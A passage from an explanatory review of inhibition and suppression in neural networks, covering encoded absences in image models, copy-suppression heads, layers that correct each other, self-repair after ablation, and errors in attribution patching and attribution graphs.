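| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

A random patch lowered VGG19's average activation by about 10%, and the least activating patch lowered it by 68%. The transformer's results are on a different scale because the researchers used the lowest value over all image positions. A random patch lowered that value by 0.04, and the least activating patch lowered it by 0.10. Patches from an earlier method, which describes units by logical rules such as "water and not blue", lowered activation no more than random ones. That method looks for patterns that don't overlap with a unit's activity, and a pattern can fail to activate a unit without inhibiting it.

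Pasting an inhibiting patch into an exciting image makes a tense image by hand. It also answers one of Hamblin and colleagues' objections to studying the lowest activations, because it shows that these patches, whatever they look like to people, suppress the unit in images where it would otherwise be active.

The effect was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in the transformer. But almost any unit with negative weights should pass this test, because it selects the patches with the lowest activation from a huge collection and then confirms that they lower the activation. The test also doesn't rule out superposition, since a patch that lowers a unit's activation only through interference still meets the definition of an encoded absence.

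With patches of 64 by 64 pixels, VGG19's average measured value fell to −0.38, so the measurements must be from before the ReLU. Any fall below zero would therefore make no difference to later layers.

*What is Missing?* also measured the effect on ResNet-50's predictions. For each correctly classified image, the researchers found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches around the border. This changed the prediction in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of these changes probably did not come from inhibition, since a patch showing another animal is also evidence for that animal. To isolate inhibition, the researchers repeated the test without letting any unit's activation rise above its original value. The least activating patches then changed 8.2% of predictions, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

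Only a handful of examples suggest what encoded absences are useful for. Some channels in ResNet-50 that responded to one kind of animal were inhibited by a closely related kind. One that supported "Border Collie", for instance, was inhibited by patterns from Leonbergers, another breed of dog. Such inhibition would help to tell similar classes apart. However, the researchers chose three patches out of eight by hand to make each example clear, and the full sets for two of the channels contained several unrelated concepts. It is unclear whether these examples contradict the human test of Hamblin and colleagues, in which inhibiting images from late layers seemed arbitrary, because a related breed could be an effective inhibitor without being what people would pick as an opposite.

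### A shortcut that relies on absence

Encoded absences matter in practice when a model learns a shortcut. In the ISIC collection of skin photographs, coloured stickers often appear next to benign lesions, so a model can learn to treat a sticker as a sign that a lesion is benign. *What is Missing?* exaggerated this correlation by adding an artificial coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one.

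A common remedy is to penalize the model during training whenever the patch gets a high importance score for the correct class, here "benign". But the model predicts whichever class has the higher output, so a patch that lowers the malignant output by 2 affects the decision as much as one that raises the benign output by 2. The usual penalty covers only the patch that raises the benign output. The researchers added a penalty on the patch's score for "malignant", computed on the same benign images. The table shows the models' accuracy on new images, averaged over five training runs.

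| Correction during training | Patches on benign lesions | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Without patches, the model with both penalties scored 0.81, the same as a model trained on clean data. The last column is a harder test, because relying on the shortcut now gives the wrong answer. There, the second penalty raised accuracy from 0.41 to 0.59, far more than the variation between runs. But the model still recognised only 43% of malignant lesions that had a patch, so the penalty had weakened the shortcut without removing it.

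The gain was as large, from 0.46 to 0.64, when only half of the training images followed the pattern. For a vision transformer it was small, from 0.56 to 0.60. The researchers also chose the penalty strength that worked best on unbiased images, which someone with only biased data could not do.

Non-target attribution also roughly doubled the computation in this experiment, which had two classes, and the overhead grows with the number of classes. Removing a concept from a photograph means putting something else in its place, so every test of the definition is approximate.

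### Negative activations and neurons with a baseline

What a low activation means depends on the activation function. Leaky ReLU, which only shrinks negative values, and tanh, which maps its input to between −1 and 1, both pass negative values on. A unit with either function can signal a pattern's presence with a positive value and its absence with a negative one, without needing another input to hold it above zero. It could equally use the opposite signs. *What is Missing?* points out that the maximising and minimising images would then swap meanings, and leaves finding such units to later work.

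A unit can also be suppressed without any negative weight. If a layer divides its activations by their total, exciting every other unit inhibits the remaining one. Hamblin and colleagues mention two similar mechanisms. One is softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities so that raising one class's score lowers the probabilities of the others. The other is activation functions that keep only a layer's largest values.

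Biological neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, but many fire steadily when nothing interesting is in view, so inhibition can lower their rate. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded from neurons in macaque visual areas V1 and V4. They trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's responses, then used the networks to screen 1.2 million images, more than a monkey could view in an experiment.

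Of the well-predicted neurons, 315 of 443 in V1 and 168 of 205 in V4 were classed as responding in a graded way to many images. These neurons tended to have a higher baseline firing rate. The images predicted to most suppress a given neuron resembled each other about as much as the images predicted to most excite it, so the suppression was specific to certain features. In V4, an image's similarity to the most exciting and most suppressing images explained 23% of the variance in these neurons' predicted responses, compared with 4% when random images replaced both.

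The recordings support part of this. Among images the monkeys had actually seen, the one with the lowest predicted response did bring these neurons below their baseline. For neurons that respond to only a few images, predictions of the lowest response were almost useless, because the response of a nearly silent neuron can hardly drop further. Inhibition is similarly invisible in the output of an inactive ReLU unit, which is already zero. However, Karantzas and colleagues found the most extreme suppressing images with the artificial networks and did not show them to the monkeys.

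### Active units that oppose the output

Inhibition of a unit is only half the matter, because an active unit can in turn inhibit the network's output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* introduced a method called CODEC to study this. It works in three steps:

1. Choose an output, usually the score of the class the network predicts.
2. Use integrated gradients to measure how much each hidden unit raised or lowered that output, for each of many images.
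3. Train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the results as combinations of a few "modes", which are groups of channels that tend to contribute together.

In ResNet-50, strongly active channels sometimes lowered the score of the predicted class, which their activations alone would not reveal. In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions also had large negative ones. Neighbouring parts of an image tend to look alike, and the researchers suggest, but did not test, that these opposing contributions may remove this redundancy, as the retina does.

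The modes identify groups of channels that matter for a class. For "black widow", removing the 2% of channels that stood out in the two most relevant modes greatly reduced the network's accuracy on that spider and left other classes largely intact. But the modes include only positive contributions, so they don't show which channels work together against a class. According to the paper's formulas, CODEC also sums a channel's contributions over the whole image before taking the positive part. A channel that contributes +5 in one place and −5 in another therefore counts as zero, which hides the kind of cancellation found in the early layers.

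The clearest sign of opposition came from a vision transformer, ViT-B. The researchers also trained autoencoders on its ordinary activations and looked for the mode that best matched each class. In the deeper half of the network, removing the most prominent hidden dimensions in that mode hurt other classes more than the matched class. The dimensions most active for a class therefore seemed to lower its score. The researchers compare this to inhibitory neurons that carry information about a visual feature in order to suppress it. They caution that summing each dimension over all image positions, as they had done for ResNet-50, may not suit the way a transformer organises its computation.

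## Suppression in language models

Most language models are transformers, whose components all add their results to a shared sum. One component can therefore subtract what another added.

### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. The list starts as a description of the token, and each layer reads it and adds to it. A typical layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a logit, or score, for every possible next token. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

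If we hold the final rescaling step fixed, each logit is the sum of one term per component, plus a constant. A component's term is its direct effect on that logit. This corresponds to a contribution measured from a reference of zero, with the logit as the pre-activation. If one head adds 3 to the logit for "Mary" and a later head subtracts 1, their combined direct effect is 2. A component can also affect the logit indirectly, by changing what later components add.

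### Heads that lower a likely answer

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small handles the two-name prompts described earlier. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. In one prompt, Mary and John visit a store and John hands someone a drink, so the right next name is "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits.

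Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct effect by replacing its output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They let the change reach the logits only along paths that avoided other heads. Replacing any of the three Name Movers sharply reduced the margin for the right name, while replacing either of the two Negative Name Movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10 (the layer and then the head, counted from zero), increased it. The negative heads attend to names as the Name Movers do, but lower the scores of those names. In a test of the heads' weights, the attended name was among the five most strongly lowered tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model to hedge, since confident mistakes greatly increase the training loss.

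The same circuit contains another kind of suppression. Four "S-Inhibition" heads reduce the Name Movers' attention to "John", the repeated name, so the Name Movers copy less of "John" into the sum.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that head 10.7 does much the same job in ordinary text, with all sorts of words. The mechanism has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
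2. The head detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights fit this account. When McDougall and colleagues simulated attention to each token in the vocabulary, that token was among the ten the head lowered most in 84.7% of cases. When they simulated a prediction of a single token, the head attended to that token more than to any other in 95.7% of cases. They also sampled predictions that the head improved, from the 5% of web-text predictions it affected most. Copy suppression accounted for 80% of the sample.

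To find out how much of the head's work this explains, they removed everything else it does. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' own logits. They then calculated

effect explained = 1 − (change in predictions with the reduced head) / (change in predictions without the head's direct effect)

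Change means the average KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result was 76.9%. Limiting only where the head attends gave 95.2%, and limiting only what it writes gave 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part lies in what the head writes. McDougall and colleagues do not explain how strongly the head acts in a given context.

Removing the head's direct effect also changed the model from overconfident to underconfident, but it is unclear whether such heads form because of their effect on confidence. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker examples in the Pythia models.

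Copy suppression fits the formal definition of counteraction well. The copying components raise the logit for "love", and head 10.7 reverses part of that rise. Copying also lowers the probability of "war", and the head counteracts this effect by lowering the logit for "love", even if it adds nothing to the logit for "war".

### Layers that undo part of the previous layer

Newer language models show a broader kind of opposition that GPT-2 lacks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what different layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for additions in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites.

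In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the additions made by neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, with some pairs as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. If the two additions are the same size, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second layer removes a fifth of what the first added. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Phi. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training but had begun to appear by 21%, so training produces it.

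A negative similarity could arise without one layer reacting to the other. To test for a reaction, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's addition from zero to twice its original size before the second layer read it. The second layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion to the addition. When they removed the addition entirely, the second layer tended to write in the direction of the missing addition instead of against it, most strongly in early layers.

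The correction is selective. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the second layer by a linear function and examined the directions in which the first layer had written most strongly. The second layer cancelled some of these almost completely and strengthened others by about half. They suggest that one layer writes several possible interpretations and the next removes the wrong ones. For "202" at the end of "1,808,202", a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They did not test this directly, but corrections were more frequent on tokens whose meaning depends on context. In Llama 3.1 8B, line breaks averaged 12.4 corrections, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability".

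This meets the definition of counteraction only if the quantity being explained is how far the residual stream points in the direction of the first layer's addition. For that quantity, the ratio is −0.2 in the example with additions of equal size. But the direction changes from token to token and may not correspond to any concept. Copy suppression, by contrast, lowers the score of a particular word.

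### Known names and the default refusal

Suppression can also switch off a model's default response. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's own neurons often mix unrelated concepts because of superposition, so the researchers trained a substitute for its MLPs with 30 million features, few of which are active at once. They labelled features by the texts that activate them.

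One group of "can't answer" features is active when the assistant says it lacks information. Features that respond to almost any user-assistant conversation activate this group, so declining is the default. Unfamiliar names activate it further, while features for known people and known answers inhibit it. The model therefore answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer for the unknown "Michael Batkin".

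Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing features in the original model.

| Question | Normal response | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | declines | activate "known answer" features | names an apparently random sport |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | inhibit "known answer" features | sometimes gives uncertain answers such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | activate "unknown name" features | does not decline |
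| A paper by Josh Batson | declines | activate "known answer" features | makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | names a paper he did not write | strongly inhibit "known" features | declines |

The Karpathy case suggests how suppression can cause a mistake. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, probably because the model recognised the researcher's name. These features inhibited the refusal even though the model lacked information about which papers he had written.

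The circuit has the same form as the heart-attack unit. The default input corresponds to chest pain, and the known name corresponds to worsening pain, which keeps the unit inactive. A full test of counteraction would first set the "known" features to zero and check whether the "can't answer" features switch on, then also remove the default input and check whether they switch off again.

The published interventions differ from this test. In the first case study of the same paper, inhibiting a feature meant setting it to a negative multiple of its original value. If Lindsey and colleagues did the same here, the "known" features went from inhibiting the refusal to promoting it. They report that the changes generally had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, and conclude that they had probably found only part of the mechanism. The experiments are therefore better evidence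 that the connection is inhibitory than that it is strong enough to prevent the refusal by itself.

### When other components compensate

A component can have a large direct effect and still seem unimportant when researchers ablate it, because later components make up for the loss. Wang and colleagues found this self-repair when they removed all three Name Movers at once. The margin for the right name fell by only 5%, because eight "Backup Name Movers" took over. The researchers suspected that the backups arose from training with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network.

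McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout. They ablated each layer's attention and each MLP on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. Ablating a layer removes its direct effect on the top answer's logit and can also disrupt later layers, so the logit should fall by at least the direct effect. For most layers and prompts, it fell by less. When they ablated middle layers, changes in later layers offset about 70% of the reduction.

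McGrath and colleagues identified two causes. Sometimes a later attention layer added more to the answer's logit, which they called the Hydra effect. In other cases, late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. The table shows a simple version of each, with components A and B. In the erasure case, an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), A adds 1 to a logit and B subtracts 70% of whatever A adds. In the backup case, A adds 1, and B adds 1 only if A is missing.

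| Case | Both present | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both cases A has a direct effect of 1, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3 in one case and not at all in the other. With erasure, B counteracts A with a ratio of (0.3 − 1) / (1 − 0) = −0.7. A does not counteract B, because B does nothing when A is absent.

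With backup, the two components are redundant, like the two inputs to the saturating sum, and neither counteracts the other's effect on the logit. Inside B, however, A counteracts the signal that would otherwise activate B. Removing B first and then A reveals A's full effect of 1 in both cases.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much erasure matters in the name task. After they removed the Name Movers, 39% of the compensation from later heads came from the two negative heads, which had less copying to suppress. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which attend more to a name when the Name Movers don't copy it.

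Rushing and Nanda extended the study to single heads and ordinary text in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a head that had supported the right token raised that token's logit.

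Part of this compensation comes from the final rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·(change in direct effect)

For a logit of 10, a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Rescaling has made up for 0.19 of the 0.5 loss, although no other component has changed its output. The head had therefore been suppressing the other contributions through division, as can happen in image models. By a rough estimate, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

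Neurons that normally erase a head's effect also contribute to self-repair. In Llama-7B, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP often made up for 10% or more of an ablated head's direct effect. The neurons involved differ from token to token. In the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete self-repair does limited harm when the aim is only to find the important components, because a few components matter far more than the rest. Self-repair could still hide a component that has a complete backup, or change whether a borderline component is judged important. The 2026 experiments on GPT-2 small's backup heads, described earlier, addressed this by removing heads in combination.

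### Opposing paths in gradient estimates

Activation patching is an ablation that replaces a component's activation with its value on another prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, each requiring a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two runs and one gradient calculation:

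estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − actual activation) × gradient

The estimate can fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4, so the true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 25%, the estimate is 5 − 5 = 0, and the neuron drops off the list of important components.

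Kramár and colleagues found signs of such cancellation in Pythia-12B. They compared three important neurons that attribution patching had missed with typical neurons, dividing the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, but two of the missed neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. If their direct and total effects had the same sign, overstating the indirect effect by about 23% and 9%, respectively, would have reduced the estimated total effect to zero. The third neuron had no direct effect, so only cancellation between indirect paths could explain that case.

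The proposed remedy, GradDrop, repeats the gradient calculation once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides the total by the number of layers minus one.

Suppose the neuron above is in the first layer of a four-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through the third. Blocking the first layer gives 0, because it blocks the neuron itself. Blocking the second or fourth also gives 0, because the two paths still cancel. Blocking the third leaves only the direct effect, 5. The final score is 5/3, or about 1.7. This overstates the true effect of 1, but it makes the neuron a candidate again for testing with real activation patching.

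GradDrop takes longer because it needs one gradient calculation per layer. It also uses absolute values, which remove the sign of each effect, so it can find a neuron whose effects cancel but cannot show which path suppresses the other. It helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

Attention causes a different error. If a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change has almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero, even when a large change would redirect the head. This resembles the zero gradient of an inactive ReLU unit. Kramár and colleagues correct the error by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the later steps. In their tests on attention components, this correction produced most of the improvement.

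Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network bends the effect of a change, not to the component itself. They measured this curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes, in three models. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their correction adds the missing term:

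corrected estimate = g·δ + ½·δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in activation, g is the gradient, and H contains the second derivatives of the output. The reliability score is the size of the added term divided by the size of g·δ, and a high score marks an estimate that needs correction. When paths cancel, g·δ is close to zero and the score tends to be high, so the method flags many of the cases that worry Kramár and colleagues.

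Zhang and Wang divide large changes into steps and apply the correction at each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

The heart-attack unit shows why the number of steps matters, although a ReLU is not smooth enough for the error bounds to apply. At (1, 1), the gradient and second derivatives are all zero, so the one-step correction puts the effect of removing worsening pain at zero. Five steps start at x₂ = 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The unit is active at the last four points, and each adds 0.2, so the estimate is 0.8, close to the true effect of 0.9.

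Chest pain still gets zero, because even a perfect estimate of an ablation cannot give credit to a feature whose removal has no effect.

### Suppressed features missing from the graph

The method behind the refusal study draws attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another on a particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give each connection from a source feature to a target feature the value

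connection = source activation × weight

The connections leading into a feature add up to its pre-activation, so they are signed contributions with a reference of zero.

But the graphs include only active features, so they can show suppression that weakens a feature but not suppression that turns it off completely. If the heart-attack unit were in such a graph, a patient with mildly worsening pain would produce connections of +0.9 and −0.5. For a patient with both symptoms at full strength, the unit would be inactive, so the graph would omit it along with its connections of +0.9 and −1. A graph for the Michael Jordan question would likewise omit any "can't answer" feature that the known name had switched off, even though that feature's inactivity helps explain why the model answers.

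Only about a hundred features are active at each token position, out of as many as 30 million, so showing every inactive feature isn't practical. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed ones by comparing a prompt containing a known name with one containing an unknown name, and looking at features active on at least one of them. In effect, the second prompt serves as a reference input. This works well if someone already suspects what has been suppressed and can write a suitable prompt.

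Ameisen and colleagues also suggest a search that doesn't need such a guess. They propose ablating active features and looking for inactive ones that are "one ablation away" from switching on. If this means removing one feature at a time, the search would miss joint suppressors, and the features for the known person and the known answer may well be joint suppressors.

Looking at the weights without choosing a prompt only partly solves the problem. Many of these weights are interference, and one way to filter them out is to keep only connections between features that are often active together. But this would discard the strongest inhibitory connections, because a feature that always silences another is never active at the same time as that feature.

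A graph also describes the substitute model, which may work differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. A negative connection in the graph is therefore a hypothesis to test in the original model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets researchers draw these graphs for popular open-weight models.

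Suppression that works through attention is harder to see, because the method treats each head's attention pattern as fixed. In the "love and war" example, a graph could show the earlier "love" lowering the logit for "love", but not that the head attended to that word because earlier components were predicting it as the next word. The S-Inhibition heads would be even harder to identify, because they mainly change where other heads attend.
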